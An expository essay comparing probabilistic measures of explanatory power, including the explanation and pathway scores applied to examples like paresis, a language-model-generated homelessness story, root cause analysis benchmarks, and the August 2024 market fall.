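Someone who asks for an explanation of an event already knows that it happened, so for that person its probability is now 1. Peter Gärdenfors therefore used the probabilities the person would have after giving up the belief that the event happened but keeping as many other beliefs as possible. Hindsight bias makes it hard to estimate these probabilities honestly. Under Gärdenfors's definition, x explains y if the person did not already know x and x would raise the probability of y for someone with those beliefs. The explanatory power of x is P(y given x) − P(y).

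Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, object that equal increases in probability can differ greatly in importance. One explanation may raise an event's probability from 0.500001 to 0.51, and another from 0.000001 to 0.01. Both increases are 0.009999, but the first event remains about as likely as a coin landing heads, while the second becomes 10,000 times as likely. They therefore use the ratio P(y given x) / P(y).

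Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger's measure, from 2011, belongs to a family of probabilistic measures that Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, trace back to Karl Popper and the statistician I. J. Good. It compares how probable the cause is when the event happens with how probable the cause is when the event does not:

[P(x given y) − P(x given not y)] / [P(x given y) + P(x given not y)]

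It runs from −1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, it equals (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the factor by which x multiplies the odds of y.

The explanation score comes from Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, who wanted to find which combination of factors had caused a fault in a cloud computing system or a particular output of a machine-learning model. For a target event y, it is

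1 − log P(y given do(x)) / log P(y).

The fraction is the surprise that remains after an intervention brings about the cause, divided by the original surprise, so the score is the share of the surprise that disappears. The score is 1 if the cause makes the event certain, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the event less likely. The base of the logarithm does not matter because it cancels.

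Hempel's sweepstakes ticket makes a good comparison with paresis. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 1 million people have one ticket each and there is one prize. As with syphilis, 1% of people have the cause, and nobody without it can have the effect. A ticket holder has a one in a million chance of winning, compared with 1 in 100 million for someone we know nothing about. Suppose also that no hidden factor distorts the comparison in either case, so that the effect is equally probable whether we observe the cause or bring it about.

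| | Paresis, explained by syphilis | Winning, explained by owning a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| P(y) | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| P(y given x) | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Difference | 0.099 | 0.00000099 |
| Ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Schupbach and Sprenger's measure | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Explanation score | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The difference is small for paresis and almost zero for the ticket. It cannot exceed P(y given x), so it can be close to 1 only if the cause makes the event highly probable. Hempel would prefer this measure to the other three.

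The ratio is the same in both cases because it measures only how much the probability grew, not how small it remains. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure hardly distinguishes the two cases either. It is 110/112 for paresis, whose odds grow by a factor of 111, and 99/101 for winning, whose odds grow by a factor of 100. For any rare event, multiplying the odds by a large factor brings this measure close to 1.

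Only the explanation score combines the size of the increase in probability with how improbable the event remains. Paresis has a surprise of about 10 bits, of which syphilis removes 6.6 and leaves 3.3. The ticket also removes 6.6 bits, but winning has a surprise of 26.6 bits, so 20 remain. This fits our reaction to the two explanations quite well. Syphilis accounts for most of what was unusual about the patient, while the ticket leaves most of the winner's luck unexplained. If only ten people in the country had tickets, the ticket's score would be 7/8, and "he had one of the ten tickets" would be a good answer to someone who asked why he won.

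### What the explanation score does and does not credit

Oesterle and colleagues use do(x) so that effects get no credit for explaining their causes. Everyone with paresis has had syphilis, so P(syphilis given paresis) is 1. If the score used ordinary conditional probability, paresis would explain syphilis perfectly. But giving somebody paresis by some other means would not give them syphilis, so the actual score is 0. Using do(x) also lowers a falling barometer needle's score for explaining rain from 0.84 to 0.

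If the hidden trait existed, the score would divide the credit between it and the infection. Infection alone scores 2/3. The trait alone scores 1/3, because giving it to everyone would raise the probability of paresis to 1 in 100. Together, the two conditions score 1. The infection gets more credit because it is rarer. Oesterle and colleagues wanted this result because, among the conditions an event needed, the unusual one is generally the more interesting explanation.

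Separate scores do not always add up to the combined score. Suppose a computer system fails only when two components fail together, and both are healthy. The health of either one fully explains why the system is working, so each gets a score of 1, and so does the pair.

The score can also behave strangely when the event was not surprising. Suppose that one component fails 10% of the time and the other 80% of the time, so the system works 92% of the time. On one occasion the reliable component has failed, the other happens to be healthy, and the system works. Forcing the reliable component to fail would lower the probability that the system works to 20%, and as an explanation of why it works, that failure gets a score of −18.3. The large number arises because the event had only 0.12 bits of surprise to begin with, and the formula divides by that. For rare events this problem disappears. (When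 an explanation has several steps, Haghighat and Janzing use a stricter version, the pathway score.)

### Necessity and sufficiency

Scriven and Hempel were considering different properties of a cause, which can be expressed as two probabilities. The probability of necessity was, for Ann's aspirin, the probability that her headache would have lasted without it. For paresis it is 1, because nobody develops paresis without syphilis. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither happened. For paresis it is 0.1, because 10% of people with neither syphilis nor paresis would have developed paresis if they had caught syphilis. The sweepstakes ticket also has a probability of necessity of 1, but its probability of sufficiency is about one in a million.

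None of the four measures directly tests what would have happened without the cause. An explanation could therefore score well even though the event would have happened anyway, but Haghighat and Janzing prove that this is unlikely for rare events under two assumptions. The cause must never prevent the event in anyone (monotonicity), and no hidden factor may influence both the cause and the event (no confounding).

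Write E for the explanation score. Multiplying its definition by log P(y) gives

E × log P(y) = log P(y) − log P(y given x),

where P(y given do(x)) equals P(y given x) because there is no confounding. Removing the logarithms gives

P(y)^E = P(y) / P(y given x).

Under the two assumptions, the lower limit for Ann's aspirin, 1 − 1/RR, becomes the exact probability of necessity:

PN = 1 − P(y given not x) / P(y given x).

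P(y) is an average over people with and without the cause, and the cause does not lower the probability, so P(y given not x) cannot be larger than P(y). Replacing it with P(y) can only make the right-hand side smaller. Therefore

PN ≥ 1 − P(y) / P(y given x) = 1 − P(y)^E.

For paresis the bound is 1 − 0.001^(2/3) = 0.99, just under the true value of 1. It is also 1 minus the inverse of the ratio, or 1 − 1/100. The rarer the event, the less of its surprise a cause has to remove before it is probably necessary:

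| Probability of the event | Lowest PN if the score is 0.2 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

Anything capable of producing a rare event must itself be rare, because otherwise the event would be common. Once we have found one such cause in a particular case, it would be a coincidence if another were present too.

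A high explanation score does not guarantee a high probability of sufficiency. In an example from Haghighat and Janzing, a cause raises the probability of an event from one in a trillion to one in a hundred. Its explanation score is 5/6, but its probability of sufficiency is only about 0.01. They consider the low sufficiency unimportant for explaining an event that has already happened, because sufficiency concerns cases in which neither the cause nor the event occurred. Sufficiency matters more for predicting who will fall ill.

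The bound depends more on the absence of confounding than on monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the formula for PN gives a lower limit instead of an exact value, as it did for Ann, but the bound needs only a lower limit. Confounding can make the bound wrong. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest, where either match would burn everything down. If they planned the fire together, the first match has an explanation score of 1, and the bound puts its probability of necessity close to 1. The true value is 0, because the second match would have burned the forest anyway. The bound fails because the plan is a common cause of both matches and guarantees the coincidence that the argument treats as unlikely.

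### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl still count the first match as a cause. Their definition lets us change other factors when we test whether a cause made a difference. If we imagine that the second arsonist dropped no match, the forest burns with the first match and survives without it. They define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of the event.

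They take from Gärdenfors the idea that an explanation depends on what the listener knows. Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. A close friend who knows about the job but not the dangers of asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. A doctor who knows the dangers but not Mr Johansson needs to hear about the job, although the cause of the cancer is the same.

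The difference between a cause and an explanation also appears in a second version of the fire example, in which the forest burns only if both arsonists drop their matches. Each match is then a cause. But somebody who learns one arsonist's name will want to know who the accomplice was, so Halpern and Pearl say that only the two matches together explain the fire. By the same reasoning, if a hidden trait determines which infected people develop paresis, somebody who learns only of the infection still has reason to ask why the paresis developed.

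An explanation score means little unless we know whose probabilities it uses, and this helps to settle the dispute between Scriven and Hempel. A relative who knows nothing of the patient's history starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for paresis, and learning about the syphilis removes two thirds of the surprise. A doctor who has treated the patient for syphilis starts at 1 in 10. For the doctor, P(y) and P(y given do(x)) are both 0.1, so the explanation score of syphilis is 0. The doctor wants to know why this patient developed paresis when most infected people do not, and "because he had syphilis" does not answer that question.

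People who ask "why?" may also want a reason for a belief. Chajewska and Halpern distinguish asking why David has a certain disease from asking why his doctor believes he has it. David's symptoms answer only the second question, because they cause the doctor's belief but not the disease. In the same way, a patient's paresis can explain how a doctor knows about the syphilis.

### Weighing power against prior probability

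All four measures depend only on the probability of the event with and without information about the cause, and ignore how probable the cause itself was. Chajewska and Halpern object to this with the example of a symptom that two diseases, one common and one rare, produce equally often. Both diseases have the same explanatory power on these measures, but a doctor should suspect the common one. The prior probability matters while we are still choosing between explanations, but if a reliable test has already found the rare disease, its rarity no longer counts against it.

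The measures also don't penalize irrelevant details. "He had syphilis and was born on a Tuesday" gets the same values as "he had syphilis" on every measure, because paresis is equally likely in infected people born on any day. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, avoid this by dividing the probability of the event when the explanation is true by its probability when the explanation is false. The result is infinite for syphilis alone, because nobody without syphilis develops paresis. It falls to 116.5 for syphilis plus a Tuesday birth, because the people for whom that explanation is false include infected people born on other days.

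I. J. Good's solution, from 1977, was to subtract a penalty for improbable explanations. Good called the result explicativity:

log [P(y given x) / P(y)] + γ log P(x)

The first term is the logarithm of Chajewska and Halpern's ratio. The second is negative because P(x) is less than 1, and its weight is γ, a number between 0 and 1 that Good suggested setting to ½. If γ is 0, only explanatory power counts. If γ is 1, then by Bayes' rule the sum equals log P(x given y), the logarithm of the probability that the explanation is true given the event.

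Suppose 1 person in 64 has a symptom. A common disease affects 1 person in 64 and a rare one affects 1 in 16,384, and each produces the symptom in half of the people who have it. Either disease makes the symptom 32 times as likely, an increase of 5 bits in log probability. The table also includes the empty explanation "something caused it", which is always true and does not change any probabilities.

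| | γ = 0 | γ = ½ | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Rare disease | 5 | −2 | −9 |
| "Something caused it" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When γ is 0, the two diseases tie. When γ is 1, the empty explanation ranks first, because no statement is more probable than one that cannot be false. Setting γ to ½ ranks the common disease first and subtracts 1.4 bits from the score of any explanation that adds that the person was born on a Tuesday.

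However, giving the prior a weight of ½ is a compromise, and it can mislead someone who wants to know what happened. In the warehouse fire case, it mistakenly made the plot look as good as the ordinary account, when the odds against the plot were still 32 to 1.

According to Yuan and colleagues, Chajewska and Halpern compare explanations by explanatory power and prior probability separately, without combining them into one number, and leave the choice to the user when one explanation has more power and the other is more probable. This avoids an arbitrary γ, but it does not settle the warehouse case, where the plot has more power and the ordinary account is more probable. To decide whether there was a plot, an investigator has to give the prior its full weight and then look for evidence other than the two lapses that first suggested the plot.

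## How a man became homeless: scoring a chain of causes step by step

Explaining paresis by syphilis takes one step, but most explanations of surprising events take several. Haghighat and Janzing adapted the explanation score to chains of events and tried it on a story generated by a language model.

They asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, how an imaginary person in the United States might have become homeless for the long term. The model had to answer with a causal graph of no more than five events, and to describe each event in enough detail to make the next one likely. Only the root causes could go unexplained. It gave this chain:

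- **A.** A man of 35 has had schizophrenia since he was 19. Gaps in his Medicaid cover (public health insurance for people on low incomes) keep interrupting his medication.
- **B.** Over two years he loses three jobs in a row because of paranoid behaviour and absences.
- **C.** He has no income, spends his last $2,000 on food and medicine, and loses his rented flat.
- **D.** He has no family to turn to. His parents are dead, and his only sibling cut him off after a frightening incident during a psychotic episode.
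- **E.** He has now lived on the streets for more than 18 months.

Nothing in the story seems far-fetched. The researchers then asked the same model about each step in a separate conversation.

| Step | Model's estimate | Model's range | Surprise of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads to B | 0.55 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.9 bits |
| B leads to C | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.3 bits |
| C leads to D | 0.05 | 0.03–0.07 | 4.3 bits |
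| D leads to E | 0.20 | 0.15–0.25 | 2.3 bits |
| All four steps | 0.0044 | | 7.8 bits |

The model also put the base rate of long-term homelessness at 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is a surprise of 11 bits.

### The pathway score

The explanation score asks only whether the cause makes the target event likely. For the pathway score, every event in the chain has to be likely once the root causes have happened:

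1 − log P(all events given do(root causes)) / log P(target event)

To find the probability in the numerator, one multiplies together the probability of each event given its direct causes, leaving out the root causes because the intervention has already brought them about. In the homelessness story the only root cause is A, so the score is

1 − log(0.55 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2) / log 0.0005 = 1 − 7.8/11.0 ≈ 0.29.

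Someone who learns that A happened should therefore find the rest of the story almost three quarters as surprising as the homelessness was at first.

The pathway score cannot exceed the explanation score, because a particular route to an event cannot be more probable than the event itself. If 4% of men in situation A ended up on the streets long-term, by any route, the explanation score of A would be 0.58. Only 11% of those men (0.0044/0.04) would have taken the route through B, C and D, so naming that route lowers the score by 0.29.

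Each added event lowers the score by its surprise given its direct causes, divided by the surprise of the target. An event that follows its causes half the time has 1 bit of surprise, so it lowers the score by 0.09 when the target has 11 bits. The pathway score therefore guards against the conjunction fallacy, since extra detail can make a story more vivid but can't raise its score unless it makes later events more likely. For example, the model gave the first step, from poorly controlled schizophrenia to the loss of three jobs, a probability no higher than 65%, partly because many people with the condition have no job to lose.

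### The weak link

The step from C to D accounts for more than half of the remaining surprise. Losing the flat did not cause the man's parents to die, and C does not mention the illness that drove his sibling away. The illness is in A, but the chain has no arrow from A to D. Haghighat and Janzing suggest adding that arrow or rewriting C to include the missing information.

The model's answer also contradicted itself. Below the chain, it listed these arrows: A → B, B → C, C → E and D → E. In this list, eviction does not cause the loss of family support. Instead, the two together cause homelessness. This story is more sensible, and Haghighat and Janzing report that it scores higher. But the list gives no cause for D, although the model named A as the only root cause. If D becomes a second root cause, its 4.3 bits drop out and the score rises to about 0.68, but the story then has two unexplained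 misfortunes. The 0.68 figure assumes that C and D together lead to E only as often as D alone, which is probably an underestimate.

D fits with the rest of the man's life but doesn't follow from the event before it, so a reader who checked only whether the story made sense could easily miss the gap.

The score is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The model's estimate for the step from D to E included a figure of about 0.2% for the share of the population that is homeless long term, four times the base rate it had given elsewhere. With that figure, the target has only 9 bits of surprise and the score falls to 0.13. The score also depends on which estimates are taken from the range for each step. With the original base rate, the lowest estimates give 0.15 and the highest give 0.39. With the 0.2% base rate, the corresponding scores are −0.04 and 0.25. All of these scores are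 poor, so the verdict on the story doesn't change, but they are too imprecise to rank a story scoring 0.2 against one scoring 0.3.

### Choosing the root causes

*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) points out that the usual formal models of causation have no obvious place for the everyday idea of a "root cause", because a causal graph with probabilities describes what generally happens, while a root cause is specific to one occasion. The paper's solution is to look for the event that was unusual even given its direct causes.

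Haghighat and Janzing illustrate this with a chain of four events, each of which can happen only if the one before it did. The first happens once in 1,000 cases. The second always follows the first, the third follows the second once in 1,000 cases, and the fourth, which is the target, follows the third once in 100. The target therefore has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

| Events chosen as root causes | Probability of the whole chain once they happen | Pathway score |
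|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0 |
| First | 1 in 100,000 | 3/8 |
| First and third | 1 in 100 | 3/4 |
| First, third and fourth | 1 | 1 |

The third event is a root cause, even though it comes in the middle of the chain, because it hardly ever follows from the second. The second event is as rare as the first, but it always follows from the first, so calling it a root cause would add nothing. The fourth is a borderline case because a chance of one in 100 is unusual but explains little of the target's improbability.

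The four events add 3/8, 0, 3/8 and 1/4 to the score, respectively, regardless of which others are already on the list. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the event that raises the score most, therefore builds the best list of any given length. Explanation scores do not add up in this way, as the example of the computer system with two healthy components showed.

The last row of the table reveals a loophole. Anyone can get a score of 1 by calling every event a root cause, including the target, but then the explanation is that the event happened because it happened. Haghighat and Janzing therefore set three criteria for a good pathway:

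1. Every event in it must be relevant to the target, meaning that it raises the target's explanation score when added to some set of the other events.
2. It should have few root causes.
3. Its pathway score should be reasonably close to 1, without unnecessary additions to the list of root causes.

The first criterion excludes irrelevant details, such as a birth on a Tuesday, which the explanation score let through.

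Two arguments support the second criterion in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025). First, without a limit on the number of root causes, every event could count as one, and the question would have no definite answer. Second, if the mechanisms in a system vary independently, several are unlikely to go wrong at once. The second argument is weaker when somebody picked the event for being the most extreme of many, since several moderately unusual causes may then have coincided.

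### Why strong links can make a weak chain

A story can be a poor explanation even if every link in it is strong. Haghighat and Janzing show this with an abstract example, which an invented accident makes easier to follow. On any given day, a small meteorite has a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing in the grounds of a power station. One in 1,000 of those meteorites hits the transformer, and a hit always causes a blackout. Ordinary faults also cause a blackout on one day in 1,000.

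The landing explains the hit with a score of 0.8, and the hit explains the blackout with a score of 1, but the landing explains the blackout with a pathway score of only about 0 (slightly below). The landing leaves 10 of the hit's 50 bits of surprise, which is a small share of the total but as much as the blackout's entire surprise. Once a meteorite has landed in the grounds, a hit followed by a blackout is no more likely than a blackout on an ordinary day.

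The middle event lowers the pathway score because it is much rarer than its cause. For any cause A and effect B, P(B given A) can be at most P(B)/P(A). If B is 1,000 times as rare as A, then A leads to B at most once in 1,000 times, which keeps the pathway score low however likely the later steps are.

This limit is useful because it can be calculated from the frequencies of the events alone. Suppose that 1 person in 500 is in situation A of the homelessness story and that 1 in 20,000 has lost three jobs in the way B describes. Then at most 1 in 40 people in situation A can have gone through B. The step from A to B therefore contributes at least 5.3 bits, so the story could not score more than 0.51 even if the other steps were certain. The limit would also show that the model's estimate of 0.55 for that step is wrong, without any study of how schizophrenia affects people's careers.

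A pathway score can also be negative if the chain is less probable than the target was on its own, as with the lowest estimates and the 0.2% base rate, or if the supposed cause makes the target less likely. In one example, a very rare first event always produces a second, and the target then happens once in 100,000 cases rather than the usual once in 1,000. The pathway score is 1 − 5/3, or about −0.67.

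Haghighat and Janzing compare this with a more lenient score that divides by the surprise of all three events together. The same story gets 3/4 by that measure because the first event makes the combination far less improbable, although nobody had asked why the combination happened.

### Ordinary events that matter

Some events belong in an explanation even though they were not unusual. Haghighat and Janzing show this with a coin flip and two other events. Their example could describe a machine that runs or stays off each day depending on a coin flip. A cleaner always opens the machine's cover when it is off, and opens it by mistake on one in 1,024 of the days it runs. An accident happens whenever the cover is open while the machine runs, so the probability of an accident on any given day is 1 in 2,048, which corresponds to 11 bits of surprise.

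The open cover is the root cause, but covers are open about half the time. To see why this one mattered, we also have to know the context event, which is that the machine was running. This event has a probability of one half and needs no explanation, but it determines what the open cover leads to. With the context included, the pathway score is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, because opening the cover every day would cause an accident on half of all days.

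Without the context, the records are misleading. An accident follows only 1 in 1,025 open covers, because the machine is nearly always off when the cleaner opens them. Someone who relied on this figure would give "the cover was open" a score of 0.09 and look for another cause. Here a common cause makes a real cause look harmless, whereas in the barometer example it made the falling needle look important.

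Every explanation leaves something out. Haghighat and Janzing measure how much the omissions matter with what they call the accuracy of a simplified pathway. It compares the simplified graph with the detailed one under every possible intervention on the remaining events, and under no intervention. For each case, one calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, from using the simplified probabilities instead of the true ones. The accuracy is found by dividing the largest divergence by the surprise of the target and subtracting the result from 1.

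The version with the context event has an accuracy of 1. The version without it predicts an accident on 1 in 1,025 days if someone always opens the cover, but the true figure is 1 in 2. The divergence is 4 bits out of 11, so the accuracy is 0.64. Leaving out a common cause lowers accuracy only slightly if the common cause barely affects the cause in the story or barely changes that cause's effect on the target.

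A low pathway score means that the story, even if true, does not make the event likely, while low accuracy means that the simplified story misdescribes the system. But calculating accuracy requires the detailed graph, which nobody has for a homeless man or a revolution.

### Testing a story against ordinary data

Many explanations concern quantities, such as "the river is high because it has rained a lot." The exact amounts are no use for a test, because exactly this much rain may never have fallen before. Haghighat and Janzing therefore turn "Y is large because X is large" into a claim about thresholds that can be checked against past records: when X is at least as large as it was this time, Y is often at least as large as it was this time.

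Their example has two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.5, where Y equals half of X plus independent noise. Let X be rainfall and Y the level of the river, both measured in standard deviations above average. The scores follow from the normal distribution:

| Rain at least | River at least | Probability of such a river level | The same, given such rain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
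| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 56% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.13% | 6% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.65% | 0.24 |

In the first row, the rain was extreme and the river rose about as much as expected, so the rain is a good explanation. In the last row, moderately heavy rain made an extreme river level five times as likely, but that level was still very improbable. Haghighat and Janzing would reject "because it rained a lot" as an explanation when the score is far below 0.5.

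The method assumes that more of X generally means more of Y. If both drought and flood ruin a harvest, one should therefore test whether the harvest was bad because rainfall was far from normal, not whether it was bad because there was a lot of rain. Thresholds also discard information. Suppose high water floods the cellars. If we know only that the river passed a certain mark, we don't know by how much, and the rainfall still helps us estimate that. A graph in which rain affects the cellars only through "the river was high" is therefore an approximation.

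With several variables, ordinary steps can each be a little surprising, and the surprises add up. Haghighat and Janzing prove a limit on the total. Suppose that the root causes have taken their unusual values, that all the other mechanisms work as usual, and that larger values of a cause never make large values of its effect less likely. Let m be the number of events that are not root causes, and c an amount of surprise measured with natural logarithms (1 unit is 1.44 bits). The probability that these events have a total surprise of c or more, given their direct causes, is at most

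e^(−c) × (1 + c + c²/2! + … + c^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

The homelessness story has four such events with a total of 7.8 bits, or c = 5.4. If it were a real man's history and the model's estimates were correct, the formula would give 0.21, meaning that four ordinary steps could be this surprising in about one case in five. The total is therefore little reason to think that any of them was abnormal. The weak link alone had a probability of 0.05, but the least likely of four independent steps will be at least that improbable up to 19% of the time.

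The story's low score means that it explains the man's homelessness badly, because it leaves most of the surprise in place, but the story may still be true. When the target is very rare, a low score is also evidence against the story. The total surprise of four ordinary steps exceeds 11.2 bits at most 5% of the time, however rare the target is. If the target has 30 bits of surprise, a correct pathway should therefore usually score at least 0.63, and a much lower score is evidence that some step the story treats as normal was not.

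The method makes explanations falsifiable. Blaming the man's homelessness only on his illness and interrupted treatment implies that the later steps went as they usually do for people in his position. One can check this by counting how many people who lost their jobs in similar circumstances then lost their homes. If only 5% did, instead of the model's 80%, the explanation would need another root cause at that point, perhaps an unusually harsh landlord.

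The same aim explains why Haghighat and Janzing use interventions instead of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a door slams and a heavy picture falls off the wall. In any given minute, the probability of a slam is 1 in 1,000, and the probability that the hook is so worn that a slam would dislodge the picture is 1 in a million. It is true that the picture would have stayed up without the slam, but slamming doors almost never brings pictures down. The slam has an explanation score of 1/3, and the worn hook has 2/3.

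For some purposes, the counterfactual question is still the right one to ask. An owner deciding whether to blame the person who slammed the door does not care what would have happened to other pictures. The score is useful for learning from the accident, and it points to the hook.

### Language models as authors and judges

Haghighat and Janzing hope their format will make explanations from language models easier to check. Their example only demonstrates the format. They chose this story because its flaw was instructive, so it is not evidence of how often models make such mistakes. The same model wrote the story and estimated the probabilities, so the example tests whether the model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true.

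The researchers also described B slightly differently in the two questions. For the first step, B was a man who had lost three jobs in two years. For the second, it was an inability to keep a job because of untreated psychosis. More people fit the second description, so 0.55 and 0.8 do not belong to exactly the same chain.

Some evidence suggests that models are too generous when they judge whether a story is complete. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 on chains of reasoning with missing steps, and all three gave the incomplete chains too much credit. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that judge answers to questions about images. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the explanations, and plausible explanations misled the judges. The size of the effect varied between models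 and datasets.

Models seem to do better with narrow questions about an explicit graph. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a trained human annotator on explanations based on causal graphs of physical scenes. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model also gave the same verdict on three rewordings of a question 90% of the time. Agreement with one person does not make a verdict correct, and physical scenes are easier to judge than the course of a person's life. Still, the contrast supports asking about one link at a time, as Haghighat and Janzing did. The model that put the eviction before the loss of family support gave that step only a 5% chance when asked about it alone.

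### What a high score leaves open

Haghighat and Janzing stress that even if someone repaired the homelessness story until it scored 0.95, this would not prove it true. The calculation takes the graph as given. If an arrow points the wrong way, or a hidden factor influences two of the events, the probabilities under intervention are wrong and so is the score. The probabilities may also be poor guesses even if the graph is right.

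Like the other measures of explanatory power, the pathway score does not depend on how improbable the root causes were, so the plot in the warehouse fire scores about 0.83 as an explanation of the two lapses.

This also lets an author easily raise a story's score by moving details from the middle of the chain, where they lower the score, to the root cause, where they don't. If A were "the man was ill, estranged from his family and about to lose his home", the later steps would all be likely, but the story would explain very little. The rule that root causes should be few does not prevent this, because it limits only the number of events, not how much each one contains.

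A true history can have the opposite problem, because an accurate account with dates and amounts will score lower than a vague one. Two stories' scores are therefore comparable only if both stories describe events in similar detail.

### Tests in which the true cause is known

Methods for the related problem of finding root causes compare an abnormal case with records of normal ones and rank the possible causes. They are easier to test because engineers can break a system on purpose and doctors sometimes know which gene causes a disease.

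One simple approach is to suspect whatever looks most unusual. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2024) justifies this approach. An anomaly with 5 bits of surprise should lead to one with 15 bits at most about once in 1,000 times, because otherwise the 15-bit anomaly would be more common than its score implies. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) derives a more general form of the principle that weak anomalies do not produce strong ones. The 2024 paper proves its guarantee for graphs with at most one route between any two variables. With common causes, the guarantee can fail, and an effect may look more abnormal than its root cause.

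They tested two methods of their own on simulated systems in which they had planted a fault. The first uses the causal graph to find where the surprise jumps most between a variable and its direct causes. The second ignores the graph and ranks variables by how unusual they are. In the simulations, the first method was among the best and beat the second. But on data from cloud computing services, the second method often did well, and older methods beat both in some settings. Randomly adding, removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the methods that rely on it less accurate.

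*Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a harder problem, finding the faulty gene in a patient. A mutation in a single gene can disturb the activity of many others, so the faulty gene may not stand out. The study used measurements of gene activity in skin cells from 423 patients, and for 58 of them the responsible gene was known or likely. The method does not require knowledge of which genes influence which. It searches through different orderings of the genes for one in which a single gene accounts for the whole disturbance.

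Among 19,736 genes, the method ranked the right one first in 28 of the 58 patients, in the top 5 in 38, in the top 10 in 46 and in the top 20 in 51. In 30 patients it did better than picking the most unusual gene, and in 10 it did worse. In one patient, the method ranked the right gene first even though it was only the 3,057th most unusual. A list of 20 candidates is short enough for a laboratory to check. However, Li and colleagues have no proof that the version they used for so many genes will find the right gene. It also did badly for three patients.

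Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, compared their method, SIREN, with five others on a scale where 100 means the true causes are ranked first. On random graphs with one to three planted causes, SIREN averaged 85 and the next best method 76, while ranking variables by how unusual they were scored 42. On delays in an online shop, SIREN and an older method tied at 92. In a simulated supply chain, SIREN scored 93 for its first choice, and the next best method scored 77. In all three tests, the researchers had planted the faults and supplied the causal graph, which makes the causes much easier to find. Ikram, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, study the more realistic case in which only part of the graph is known.

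These results support the assumption that a few mechanisms failed while the rest worked normally, at least in machines and single-gene diseases. They do not test the pathway score itself, which would require checking whether true stories about events with known causes score higher than false ones.

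## The market fall of 5 August 2024: explanations written the next day

An explanation of a market fall has to rest on what else happened at the time and on comparison with other days, because nobody can deliberately introduce a fault into a stock market as engineers do in a computer system.

On Monday 5 August 2024, Japan's TOPIX, a broad index of share prices in Tokyo, fell 12%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 3.0%, after losing 1.8% the Friday before. Early on Monday morning in New York, the VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month, rose 180% to almost 66, its largest one-day jump ever. It had previously reached that level only during the 2008 financial crisis and in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. By the end of the week, the S&P 500 had regained everything it had lost since Monday, and the TOPIX had regained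 most of its loss.

### Borrowed yen

The usual explanation combines three causes. Disappointing US employment figures the previous Friday made investors fear a recession, which would reduce company profits. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates. Many investors had borrowed yen to buy assets in other countries and had to sell those assets quickly.

In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates to invest in one with higher rates. Suppose an investor has $10,000 and borrows 14.4 million yen when a dollar costs 160 yen. The loan is worth $90,000, so the investor can buy $100,000 of US assets. If these earn 5 percentage points more than the loan costs, the borrowed money brings in $4,500 a year. But if the yen rises until a dollar costs 144 yen, repaying the loan takes $100,000, and the investor loses the original $10,000 even if the US assets have kept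 their value.

As an investor's losses grow, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more money as security. An investor who can't pay has to sell assets and buy yen to repay the loan. These trades lower asset prices and raise the yen, causing losses for other investors who borrowed yen. A Japanese rate rise can start this process because it makes the yen more attractive to hold, and weak US economic figures can add to it because they make US rate cuts more likely.

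In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) accept all three parts of this story but treat the forced selling as the most important. They call the news "seemingly minor" and say that the employment figures were hardly a clear sign of a worsening economy. But a long calm had encouraged investors to borrow heavily, and because few people trade in August, each sale moved prices more than usual. When volatility rose, margin calls forced more sales. The clearing house for Japanese securities, which guarantees trades, raised the deposit it requires for bets on rising share indexes by 60–80%.

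The price moves that day fit this account. The yen rose more than any other currency, followed by the Swiss franc, which carry traders also borrow. The Mexican peso, in which they often invest, fell the most of the high-interest currencies. Bitcoin and Ethereum lost up to 20%, which suggests people were selling whatever they could to meet margin calls. But frightened investors also buy yen and francs for safety and sell risky assets, so these moves don't clearly distinguish forced selling from ordinary fear.

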